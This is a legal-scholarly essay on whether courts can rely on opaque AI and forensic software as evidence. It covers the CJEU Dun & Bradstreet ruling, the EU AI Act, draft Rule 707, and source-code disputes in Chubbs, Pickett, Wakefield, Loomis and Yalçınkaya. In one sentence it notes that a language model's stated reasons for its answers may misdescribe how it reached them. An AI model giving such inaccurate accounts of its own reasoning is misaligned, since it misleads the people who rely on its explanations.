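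A good answer to one of these questions may leave the others open. Many newer systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. A developer could publish all of those numbers and still be unable to explain why the network classed this driver as drowsy. A court could give sound reasons for relying on the detector, such as its record in tests on 3,000 rested drivers, even if nobody in the courtroom knew why it had sounded.

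### Explanation in German and American trials

German law relies mainly on the court's written reasons. When a trial court relies on an expert, its judgment must state the facts the expert started from and the main steps to the conclusion, so that an appeal court can check whether the conclusion is sound. The required detail depends on how settled the method is. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that for a DNA trace from one person, with no unusual features, the trial court need only report the result as a number. For a mixed trace, the judgment must also state how many genetic markers the laboratory examined and how far they matched.

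German courts do not treat an expert's comparison of a suspect's face with a photograph as a standardized method, so the judgment has to describe which features the expert compared and how the expert assessed them. A neural network returns a similarity score but no list of features, so a judge who relied on the score alone could not write that description. The duty to give reasons can therefore create a need for an explanation of the software's output. That need would fade if the courts came to accept the software as standardized, as they did with the analysis of DNA from a single person.

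In an American federal trial, the parties explain the evidence before the verdict. A party that calls an expert has to satisfy the judge under Rule 702 that the expert's methods are reliable, which usually requires a system explanation. In criminal cases, the prosecution must also disclose its expert's opinions and the "bases and reasons for them" if the defense asks. For a human expert, that comes close to an output explanation. But an expert whose only reason is that the software returned a high score can disclose that reason without explaining the score. No one gives reasons for the decision afterwards, because the jury reports only its verdict.

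### A refused phone contract

The fullest official account of what an explanation must contain comes from a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

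The Vienna judge appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should hand over. The list included the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answers.

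In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

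Computer scientists call this last option a counterfactual explanation. The agency might tell CK, for instance, that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The method suits opaque systems because an operator only has to run the program again with one input changed, without understanding how it works. It works best when the inputs are separate facts, such as an age or an address. A single dot in a photograph means nothing by itself, so the operator would have to vary something larger, such as the lighting. The car has discarded most of the inputs behind the drowsiness alerts, so there is little left to vary.

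CK may understand an explanation and still be unable to check it. The information the agency sent her pointed to a very good credit standing, but its actual assessment had led the operator to refuse her a contract costing €10 a month. She could not have learned why the two differed from a plain-language summary. The Vienna expert's list was designed for checking an assessment, while the Court's standard was designed mainly for understanding it. A criminal defendant needs a plain account to discuss with a lawyer and the formula for an expert to examine.

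Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making that claim must give the protected material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

### How far the ruling reaches into a trial

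The ruling gives little direct help to someone facing criminal charges. A separate directive, not the GDPR, governs police and prosecutors when they investigate crimes, and its right of access does not expressly include the logic of automated decisions. The right CK used also concerns automated decisions, whereas judges or jurors decide whether to convict.

That line is less firm than it looks. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note on the case by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. A defendant might argue by analogy that a judge who draws strongly on a DNA score has let the program decide. The argument will probably fail, because the 2023 ruling concerned contracts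 and a criminal court has to weigh the other evidence too.

The Court of Justice came closer to criminal evidence in 2022, in a case about screening airline passengers for terrorism and serious crime. It held that authorities could not use self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human review. One reason was that nobody might be able to find out why the program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy in court. The case concerned who gets searched, but a defendant facing an unexplained match has the same difficulty.

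### The AI Act and what it leaves to national law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product that has to be safe. Its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk systems. Gless notes in *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* that the list includes polygraphs and systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions. It also covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. Those who make and use these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and records, and arrange human oversight.

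Software that rates whether a witness statement is truthful would clearly belong on this list if a prosecutor used it. A drowsiness detector would not, because the Act classifies systems by the purpose their maker intended. The Act therefore does little about function creep, and it would not have stopped the Swiss driver's car from discarding its sensor data. For systems on the list, the record-keeping duties may help courts more than any right to an explanation, because missing records are the one kind of opacity that nobody can fix afterwards.

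Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision made using a listed system seriously affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the authority or company that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation is closer to the reasons a judge gives for a ruling than to an account of how the system produced its output. For example, a prosecutor could reply that the software had rated a witness as unreliable and that phone records also suggested this, without having to know why the software gave that rating. EU and national law may restrict the right.

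The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and, as National Law Review reported, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as evaluating evidence, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. Since the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, defendants are unlikely to benefit much from it before the end of 2027.

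The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it properly, but it does not forbid models that nobody can explain. According to Gless, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has no explicit provisions on law enforcement's use of AI evidence. *When algorithms testify* (2026), an article on DNA analysis, therefore goes too far in interpreting the Act and the convention as adopting a "glass box" model, in which people can see how a system reaches its results.

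Criminal justice remains largely a national matter, and Gless notes that the European frameworks do not specifically regulate the use of AI as evidence. German law therefore decides whether a court may consider an AI system's output, how much weight it gets, and whether a prosecutor's failure to explain it affects the trial. European law sets some outer limits. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that criminal courts must disregard phone data that a state collected through unlawful mass retention if the accused cannot comment on the data effectively, the judges have no knowledge of the field, and the data are likely to dominate the findings. Output from an opaque system fits those conditions well, but the rule covers only evidence obtained in breach of EU law.

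### The case for interpretable models only

Two American scholars have gone further than European legislators. Brandon Garrett is a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist there who designs interpretable models. Their paper, *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), argues that if governments use AI in criminal cases at all, lawyers, judges and jurors should normally be able to understand it fully. They would allow an exception only if the government provided strong evidence for it.

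Garrett and Rudin's argument depends partly on a claim about accuracy. Courts have tolerated secret or incomprehensible systems because they assume those systems work better, which Garrett and Rudin call a myth. In their *Letter to White House* they wrote that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency. They expect opaque models to do worse in criminal justice in particular, because the data contain many errors and people cannot spot the effect of those errors in a model they do not understand.

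The evidence for this is good where a model works from a short list of facts. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again and can draw on 137 facts. For defendants from one Florida county, it was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for a formula that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions.

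Photographs and recordings are different, because nobody has a short list of facts that identifies a face. NIST found that the best face-search programs failed in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018, largely because of neural networks. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, say that most forensic fields have no statistical models that are both explainable and able to produce a likelihood ratio. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* similarly finds that algorithms often bring new capabilities to forensic science but make it less transparent. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of their training pictures, and on photographs of birds these came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. That is promising, but a blurred still from a ceiling camera is a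 harder test, and the network's measure of which parts look alike is itself learned.

Garrett and Rudin treat DNA software as a black box, while Durán and colleagues treat it as an example of clarity, because statisticians know what every parameter in the equations stands for. Both descriptions are fair, since vendors have kept code secret even for programs whose general method is public. Garrett and Rudin's best example is the New York City medical examiner's program. After a federal judge ordered the laboratory to disclose the source code, doubts about the program's accuracy came to light and the laboratory stopped using it. The case is a strong argument for disclosure, but it is weak evidence about whether interpretable models can match neural networks, because the program was not a neural network.

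### Finding the mistake in one case

Garrett and Rudin also argue that people can detect errors only in a system they understand. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found that one answer on his form was wrong, but the company that made COMPAS kept the program's weights secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score.

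An interpretable drowsiness detector might give one point each for drooping eyelids, jerky steering and two hours of driving without a break, and sound an alarm at two points. If the car stored the points, an expert could see that the driver got points for his eyelids and steering. If his eyelids always droop, the expert would subtract that point, leaving too few for an alarm. The detector's average accuracy could not reveal this problem with the driver's alert.

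This can matter more than a difference in test scores. The DNA program that failed unnoticed on one sample in 1,000 had a likelihood ratio of about 2,000, no matter how rarely it otherwise linked an innocent person to a trace. An interpretable program might make such false links in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons, apart from failures. If it failed just as often, but experts who could follow its reasoning caught nine out of ten failures, its ratio would be about 6,700. Its evidence would then be more than three times as strong, despite its worse test results.

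The figure of nine out of ten is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many failures experts catch this way. And reading the model would not reveal that the laboratory had swapped two samples. But the calculation shows that resolving the dispute over average accuracy would not settle which system a court should prefer.

Developers sometimes keep the opaque model and build a second, simpler one that imitates it and explains its outputs. Rudin objected in 2019 that an imitation that agrees with the original nine times out of ten explains the tenth case wrongly, and that if it always agreed, nobody would need the original. The reasons a language model gives for its own answers may also misdescribe how it reached them. A counterfactual explanation avoids Rudin's objection because the operator tests the original system.

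Garrett and Rudin's (2023) remaining premise is that the accused has a right to contest the evidence, so the government bears a "substantial burden" to justify using a black box. This premise holds even if opaque systems turn out to be more accurate. But an interpretable model is only one way of honoring the right to challenge evidence. Their standard, that jurors should be able to understand the system fully, is also much higher than the one courts apply to human experts, who can testify about DNA even though few jurors understand how a laboratory amplifies it.

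### The case for proven accuracy

Durán and colleagues defend the use of face and voice comparison systems that nobody can explain. People believe a weather forecast without understanding the physics because they have reason to think the forecasting process is reliable. Durán and colleagues argue that a court can likewise be justified in believing an output without knowing how the system produced it. They call this view computational reliabilism.

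Face comparison software produces a similarity score for two pictures. The examiner collects pairs of pictures with similar lighting, angle and resolution, some showing the same person twice and others showing different people. If the score in the case turns up in 3 percent of the same-person pairs and 0.01 percent of the different-person pairs, the likelihood ratio is 300. The examiner can calculate this without knowing what the network responded to.

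Measuring the strength of the evidence accurately depends on choosing the right pairs. In their account of voice comparison, Durán and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner who overlooks a relevant condition of the recording may make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is. The weather comparison is also weaker than it seems, because forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while a court seldom learns whether a match was true. The court's confidence therefore has to come from tests with known answers.

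Durán and colleagues do not think accuracy is enough by itself. They discuss a 2016 study in which Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from other people by their photographs and reported about 95 percent accuracy. Experts could explain the network's output by pointing to the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose, but the explanation would not make the output credible, because no scientific theory connects such features with crime.

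However, the example supports both sides, because knowing that the network relied on noses makes it easier to see that the result is absurd. Durán and colleagues also mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such a classifier seems successful until someone finds out what it responded to. Developers and independent testers need explanations of this kind before a system is used in court, even if the judge never hears them.

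Durán and colleagues therefore add scientific and societal grounds for trusting a system to the technical ones, which include accuracy. The scientific grounds include the knowledge that faces and voices carry identifying information. The societal grounds include an emerging consensus among specialists and the certification of the people who use the software. They expect judges and jurors to rely mostly on the societal grounds. That reliance has the same weakness as the *Frye* test, because the specialists who know a product best may have a stake in it. Durán's three co-authors work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory that carries out comparisons for criminal cases.

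Courts already accept human experts on similar terms. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology said that the way to validate fingerprint examiners was to treat them as black boxes, giving them prints whose source the testers knew and counting the mistakes. It concluded that false matches might occur as often as once in 306 cases according to one study, and once in 18 according to another. An examiner can at least point to the ridges that seemed to match, but the error rate comes from the tests and doesn't depend on that explanation.

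Defense lawyers may care less about how a model works internally than this debate suggests. In interviews for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, three of them supported algorithms in principle. They complained mainly that the assumptions, settings and limitations of commercial software are hidden, so laboratories may use it where it does not work. Three lawyers are too few to represent the profession, but these three wanted a system explanation, and a vendor could provide most of that even for an opaque network.

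The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Garrett and Rudin would let the government justify an exception and Durán and colleagues require more than a good test score. They still differ on what should happen when an interpretable alternative exists, and the answer should depend on the field. A court has little reason to accept an opaque model that works from a short list of facts, because a transparent one will probably do as well and lets the accused find mistakes. For faces and voices, insisting on an interpretable model would mean giving up accuracy that also protects innocent people, so it is better to require testing under the conditions of the case.

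### Both positions in one paragraph

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules adopted both positions in its May 2026 note to draft Rule 707, which treats an unexplainable process as usually unreliable but lets an expert's account of the training and a low error rate make up for that. The Committee compares such systems with witnesses who rely on experience, such as a police officer who interprets drug slang, and who must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. No large neural network could meet that standard, because nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions.

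The cure does not explain why the system gave a particular output, since neither the training history nor the error rate shows this. For well-tested systems, the note therefore replaces an explanation of the output with an explanation of the system and a test record, much as Durán and colleagues would. Its general presumption against unexplained systems resembles Garrett and Rudin's but is easier to overcome, because the party does not have to show that no interpretable system would have done the job.

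The reference to an expert is new. In the version that accompanied the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the party could use the training history and the studies alone to overcome the problem. The change gives the judge someone to question about how the training data were chosen, which a written study may not cover.

The wording still has a gap. The Committee attributes the problem to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". Engineers usually finish training a face-recognition network before they sell it, and its size makes it hard to explain. A prosecutor could argue that the paragraph does not apply to such a network. The Committee could close the gap by referring to any process that nobody can explain, whatever the cause.

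Under the note, the judge would ordinarily hear from an expert, but the jury might hear no explanation. In May the Committee considered a version that would have required an expert at trial, but its members preferred the one without that requirement. The note's alternative is for judges to consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable because a machine produced it.

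Such a warning applies equally to an excellent system and a terrible one, so it cannot help jurors tell them apart. A judge who admitted an unexplained output because the system had a low error rate could tell jurors the rate and the conditions under which testers measured it. In Bernstein's radiology experiment, mock jurors took false alarms into account when they learned how common such errors were.

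## Testing the system: source code, experts and cross-examination

An error rate helps jurors only if it is accurate, and often the company that sells the system has measured it. The other side needs a way to check that figure and to find out whether something went wrong in this case. A defendant cannot cross-examine a DNA program, so his ability to challenge its result depends on what the developer and the police hand over and on whether he can find someone able to examine it.

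### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose a program has linked a man to a mixed stain. His lawyer could ask for the source code, which is the program's instructions in a form people can read. She could also ask for a working copy to run, the data behind the validation studies, or the logs of the analysis in his case.

| Kind of access | What an expert could find out | What would stay hidden |
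|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the program does what its published description claims | How often a fault changes a result |
| Working copy | How the result shifts when an input or setting changes | Faults that the test runs never trigger |
| Validation data | Whether the tests resembled this case | Whether this result is right |
| Case logs | Which version, settings and inputs produced this result | Whether the method is sound |

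The best argument for reading code comes from FST, the New York City medical examiner's DNA program. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), reviewers of FST's code found a function that was missing from the method its developers had described under oath and in journals. The function dropped some DNA locations from the calculation, and two software experts told the court that it tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

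Source code is much less useful for examining a neural network, whose behavior depends mainly on the numbers it learned in training. An expert learns more by running such a system than by reading its code.

A working copy also suits defendants with little money, because testing samples takes less time than studying the program. But test runs can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one mixture in a thousand, 300 random runs have about a 74 percent chance of never triggering it. An expert reading the code might find the faulty branch in an afternoon, or might not find it at all.

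Validation data matter because a published summary may omit which samples the testers used and which version they ran. In the New Jersey case, the version that analyzed the evidence was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

Logs may be the hardest item to replace. Several DNA programs use random sampling, so two runs on the same data give slightly different answers. An expert needs a record of the original run's settings to tell ordinary variation from a fault. In a 2024 Canadian case about a refused study permit, immigration officials had deleted the spreadsheets that summarized applications for them every day. The judge said this might not be best practice but ordered no change.

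These materials are of little use without an expert, and sometimes even an expert with the code cannot check a result. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a lawsuit by Houston teachers whose school district used scores from a company's secret software to decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw the code under a court order but still could not reproduce the scores, because the software calculated them all together and checking one teacher's score required data on every other teacher's pupils. In 2017 the judge declined to force the company to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if a public body's secret system denies people a fair procedure, the remedy is to stop using it. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

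Cen and colleagues think courts are wrong to treat access as a yes-or-no question about one item, usually the code. In their view, one kind of access can often replace another, so a company reluctant to disclose its code might offer supervised testing and fuller documentation instead. That is sensible for a program that can still be run, but it does not help a driver whose car has discarded its sensor readings.

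### Chubbs: the defendant has to say why

Most of the American case law concerns TrueAllele, from Mark Perlin's company Cybergenetics. The leading decision refusing disclosure of its source code is the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), known as *Chubbs* after the defendant.

In 1977 somebody strangled a seventeen-year-old woman in her apartment in Long Beach. Police reopened the case decades later and arrested Martell Chubbs in August 2012. The next month a laboratory matched his DNA to sperm from the victim's body and estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans had the same profile. Prosecutors then sent the material to Cybergenetics, which reported a match 1.62 quintillion (1.62 billion billion) times more probable than coincidence. The defense said DNA was the only evidence against Chubbs and asked for the source code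 so that it could question Perlin about the gap between the two figures.

The trial judge agreed. He held that Chubbs could not confront Perlin properly without the code, though he did not think it was necessary for deciding whether scientists accepted the method. He offered an order to keep the code confidential, and when the prosecution still refused to hand it over, he excluded the TrueAllele results.

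The appeal judges reversed him. They borrowed a test from a civil dispute over a tire maker's formulas, under which a party who wants a trade secret must make a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary. Chubbs's DNA expert had declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but had not explained what he would do with it. Perlin had explained that he thought access useless because TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code and scientists can test a program on samples whose contributors they know. The defense already had the manuals, the patent documents and many articles, and the court thought the lawyer's evident grasp of the method undercut her claim to need more.

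This last step is weak because, as FST showed, a person can understand what a program should do without knowing whether it does it. The court had a better reason to ask for specifics, since a judge cannot weigh a need that nobody has described. But a defendant may have to see the code before he can say what is wrong with it. Cen and colleagues call this a catch-22 and use the phrase "privatization of proof" for the result, in which a company controls the evidence and can insist on a justification that only the evidence would supply.

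It is not clear that the source code would have helped Chubbs much. His lawyer was troubled by the gap between one in 10,000 and 1.62 quintillion, and running other programs is a simpler way to investigate it. Cybergenetics (2022) reports results from nine methods on the same data, ranging from about 10,000 to TrueAllele's figure. STRmix gave about 25 quadrillion, and two versions of LikeLTD differed by a factor of about 1,700. All nine results incriminated Chubbs. Cybergenetics sells TrueAllele, and a larger number is not necessarily more accurate, but the comparison suggests that the dispute was about how strongly the evidence incriminated him. When the figures are this large, the chance of an undetected failure matters far more than the choice of program. Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and received seven years and eight months.

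A later California ruling, *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018, on Justia), went further. The appeal court refused a San Diego defendant STRmix's source code, the program itself and its developer's internal validation studies, leaving only the user manual open for argument. Refusing both the code and the program is hard to justify, because if code review is overrated, there is more reason to let the defense run its own copy.

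### Pickett: the same program, the opposite answer

On an April night in 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. One man died, and a bullet hit a ten-year-old girl in a car. The officers chased the gunmen and arrested Corey Pickett and another man within a few blocks. Ordinary DNA analysis showed that Pickett was the main contributor to two samples from a ski mask found along his route. The DNA traces from a revolver were too poor for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked him to the gun.

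New Jersey still used the *Frye* test of general acceptance. Perlin testified for two days at the hearing, and before cross-examining him the defense asked for the source code. He replied that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to get through it. Cybergenetics was willing to let an expert inspect the code on a computer the company supplied, under video surveillance. The expert could take notes only by hand and would have to accept automatic liability of a million dollars for any breach.

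The trial judge thought this was enough, but the New Jersey Appellate Division disagreed and ordered access to the code and its development records, including bug reports and change logs, under a suitable protective order. Like the California judges, it required the defendant to show a particular need. It told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including what experts say in support; how specific the request is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else relevant to the case.

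Both courts asked the defendant to show a particular need, so the legal test alone doesn't explain the opposite results. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of FST and STRmix. He explained how engineers check that software carries out its design, and why a ban on running the code or taking electronic notes would defeat the purpose of a review. By 2021 the defense could also point to the FST affair. And the New Jersey Supreme Court had previously ordered the maker of the Alcotest breath tester to disclose its code, which turned out to contain errors.

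The California judges also counted peer review in TrueAllele's favor, while the New Jersey judges asked who had written the articles. People connected with Cybergenetics or with law enforcement had taken part in 35 of the 36 validation studies, and Perlin was an author of six of the seven that had passed peer review. A developer has to test its product, and such studies can be sound, but no outsider had checked whether the code carried out the published method.

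It is odd that Chubbs, who faced a murder charge based on DNA alone, did not get the source code, while Pickett, whom officers had chased from the scene, did. A test that depends on how well the defendant's expert writes favors defendants who can find someone like Adams. Judges could give more weight to how much of the case rests on the output. The New Jersey test does not mention this factor, but it lets judges consider other relevant ones.

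The New Jersey court's opinion states that a review of STRmix's code exposed errors that led to misleading results, and a brief to the court mentioned sixty criminal cases affected by one mistake. Two weeks after the ruling, the company behind STRmix (2021) said publicly that some of the information in the briefs was incorrect. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* credits the program's creators with disclosing the errors, which as far as anyone knew had understated matches. If developers found the mistakes themselves, STRmix is a poor example of what outside review achieves. The ruling's reasoning doesn't depend on it, because FST and the Alcotest are better examples.

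In 2023, New Jersey replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a test modeled on *Daubert*. The argument for access should still hold, because a judge who must examine testing and error rates would find an independent check at least as useful.

### Trade secrets and the terms of inspection

*Pickett* is the exception. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele cases in which the parties fought over the source code, and judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. The admissibility test made little visible difference. State courts applying *Frye* refused in twelve of thirteen cases, and state courts applying *Daubert* refused in all three, though whether a method has been tested is an express *Daubert* factor. The defendant won disclosure in the only federal case, but one case is too few to support a conclusion. All three successful requests came fairly late in the series, and the defendants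 could cite faults that reviewers had found in similar software.

A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it. Perlin had reason to worry about competitors because at least ten other groups were developing similar programs, but a defense expert is not a competitor. Companies that sue each other over software regularly exchange code under orders that forbid using it outside the lawsuit. Pickett's lawyers proposed a similar order, which excluded anyone with an interest in a rival product, kept the code on a computer that Cybergenetics would provide, and exposed violators to civil and criminal penalties. It allowed the expert to run software on the code and copy the relevant lines into a report.

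By the time of the appeal, the prosecution accepted that some inspection was possible, so the dispute was about the conditions, which can make access worthless. In the copyright suit between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers had to search the training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, most of the results lost their file names and folder structure and became unreliable. The two sides disagree about who was at fault. A defendant awaiting trial would seldom have the money to redo that much work.

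Cen and colleagues propose that judges decide disputes over access to an AI system in three steps. The judge first asks whether the party could prove its point without more access, and whether it could do so with everything the company has. Next, the judge compares the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of the least access needed to reproduce the basic claim. Finally, the company may offer a less sensitive substitute that works as well.

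The first and last steps are practical, and the first would have required the *Chubbs* judges to say what else could have settled the discrepancy. The middle step requires numbers nobody has, such as the probability that an expert leaks the code multiplied by the loss the leak would cause. It also suits plaintiffs, who have a claim to reproduce, better than the accused, who only have to create doubt. In criminal cases, a better baseline would be to disclose whatever an independent expert needs to repeat the prosecution's result and vary its assumptions. For a DNA program, that would ordinarily mean a working copy, the case data and the settings, with the code added if the runs raise questions or if no outsider has examined it.

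### Wakefield: can the accused confront a program?

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors may use an absent person's testimonial statement (roughly, one made with a prosecution in view) only if that person is unavailable and the defense has had a chance to cross-examine them. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to laboratory work. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that a prosecution expert may not present an absent analyst's findings as the basis for an opinion that depends on those findings being true.

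John Wakefield tried to extend the right to confront witnesses from analysts to software. A New York jury had convicted him of strangling a man with the cord of a guitar amplifier, and TrueAllele had linked him to DNA on the cord and the victim's body. Perlin testified, but Wakefield did not get the source code. He argued that the program was his real accuser and that he could not confront it without the code.

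An intermediate court rejected this in 2019, in a ruling excerpted by New York Appellate Digest (2019). The judges agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, but held that the "declarant", the legal term for someone who makes a statement, was Perlin and not the code. They described the result as the joint product of people and technology, and added that an artificial intelligence-type system might be a declarant in another case.

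The state's highest court affirmed in 2022. In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) wrote that the trial judge had been entitled to find the program's approach generally accepted. The court had ruled the other way on FST two years earlier, but as *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) explains, the trial judge in that case had admitted the results without a hearing, while Wakefield had received one. The majority also held that questioning Perlin satisfied the right of confrontation, because analysts set the program's parameters and reviewed its output. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed only with the result, disputed this by quoting Perlin's testimony that "TrueAllele does the work, we don't."

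Both are partly right. People choose how many contributors to assume and the level below which a signal counts as noise, and cross-examination can expose these choices. In the California drug case, changing the noise threshold changed STRmix's result by a factor of millions, and a lawyer could ask an analyst why the laboratory had picked one value and what result another would have given. But questioning Perlin would not have revealed a coding mistake he did not know about. Wakefield was also able to question the man who designed the program, whereas in most trials the witness will be a laboratory employee who has learned to operate it.

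Roth explains that cross-examination is limited because the output comes from the machine's operation and not the programmer's thinking, so the programmer's memory and sincerity are irrelevant. She compares machine evidence with eyewitness identification. Questioning does little to reveal when an honest eyewitness is certain but wrong, so American courts examine before trial how the police ran the lineup. Software is even better suited to early scrutiny because the same program is used in many cases, and testers can examine it once for all of them.

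If a court declared a program to be a witness, a literal reading of the confrontation right would exclude its output whenever the prosecution offered it, however accurate the system, because nobody can cross-examine a neural network. A looser reading would let the defense test the program before trial, an opportunity Pickett obtained without any ruling that software can testify. In California, however, *Chubbs* held that confrontation is a right at trial and does not entitle the accused to privileged material beforehand, so it helps a defendant least when he is preparing his questions.

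According to New York Appellate Digest (2022), *Wakefield* leaves open whether a future defendant in New York could see the code under a protective order, as Rivera suggested.

### Loomis: a secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the risk program that also figured in Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearing. The scores rated Loomis a high risk on all three of the program's scales. The judge mentioned them in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

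Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not check the scores because the company kept secret how the program weighed its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2016. It reasoned that he could see the scores and the answers they were based on, and could correct any false answer. Studies in other states had found the program reasonably accurate.

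Correcting the inputs has some value, but Loomis, like Rodríguez, could not have shown how much a wrong answer had raised his score. He also could not learn from studies of people in other states whether the program was accurate for offenders in Wisconsin.

The court required every report with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that the company had withheld the weights, that the scores rest on group data, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population. It also barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who follows the warning has to discount the score without knowing by how much.

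*Loomis* does not set a precedent for proving guilt, because American sentencing judges may consider much that a jury could not hear, and a forecast is a different kind of claim from an account of what happened. Still, its reasoning resembles that of *Chubbs*, since both courts accepted a general description of the system and someone else's validation studies as enough. The defendant's real protection in *Loomis* was the limit on how much the score could count, and that protection disappears when the machine's output decides the case.

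### Yalçınkaya: when the data decide the case

After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkish prosecutors charged tens of thousands of people with belonging to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which Turkish courts regard as an armed terrorist organization. Much of the evidence concerned ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The intelligence service had obtained data from the app's server in Lithuania, and investigators matched it with internet traffic records to identify users. The Court of Cassation, which hears final criminal appeals, took the view that only members of the organization used ByLock, so anyone who had used it could be convicted largely on that basis.

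ByLock evidence is opaque digital evidence, but it did not come from AI, because no model inferred anything from examples. It is relevant here because the defendants received conclusions about themselves but could not examine the basis for them.

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in Kayseri, was sentenced to six years and three months in prison in 2017. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of the messaging app ByLock, though the courts also cited his account at a bank linked to the Gülen movement and his membership of a trade union and an association. He denied using ByLock, and mistakes were a real possibility. In December 2017, prosecutors in Ankara acknowledged that other apps had redirected more than 11,000 phone numbers to ByLock's server without their owners' knowledge.

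In September 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that Yalçınkaya's trial was unfair. The Court decides only whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, not what evidence national courts may admit or how much it proves. It did not find that the data were false or that Yalçınkaya had never used the app.

The trial was unfair because of how the Turkish courts had treated his attempts to test the evidence. He had asked for the raw data, and no judge explained why he could not have the part that concerned him. The courts did not answer his request for an independent examination of the data's content and integrity, or give him a proper chance to comment on the decrypted material. The prosecution had put its ByLock reports in the file, but the Court thought he still had an interest in the data the authorities had used to produce them. (Germany's Constitutional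 Court had reasoned similarly about speed cameras in 2020.) The Turkish courts also did not address his arguments about whether the data were reliable and whether only Gülen's followers used the app.

A state may still keep some material secret, for instance to protect intelligence methods, but it must give reasons and make up for the disadvantage. An examination by an independent expert could help do that. The Court takes a similar approach to absent human witnesses. As Gless summarizes it, the Court asks whether there was a good reason for the absence, whether the conviction rested solely or decisively on the witness's statement, and whether other safeguards compensated.

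The European Court of Human Rights did not need to decide whether a server can be a witness, because the European right to a fair hearing covers evidence of any kind. Wakefield's case, by contrast, depended largely on who had made the statement. The European right is therefore a better basis for challenging opaque systems, but it is vaguer. An American lawyer who wins the confrontation argument keeps the testimony out, while a European lawyer has to persuade a court that the whole trial was unfair.

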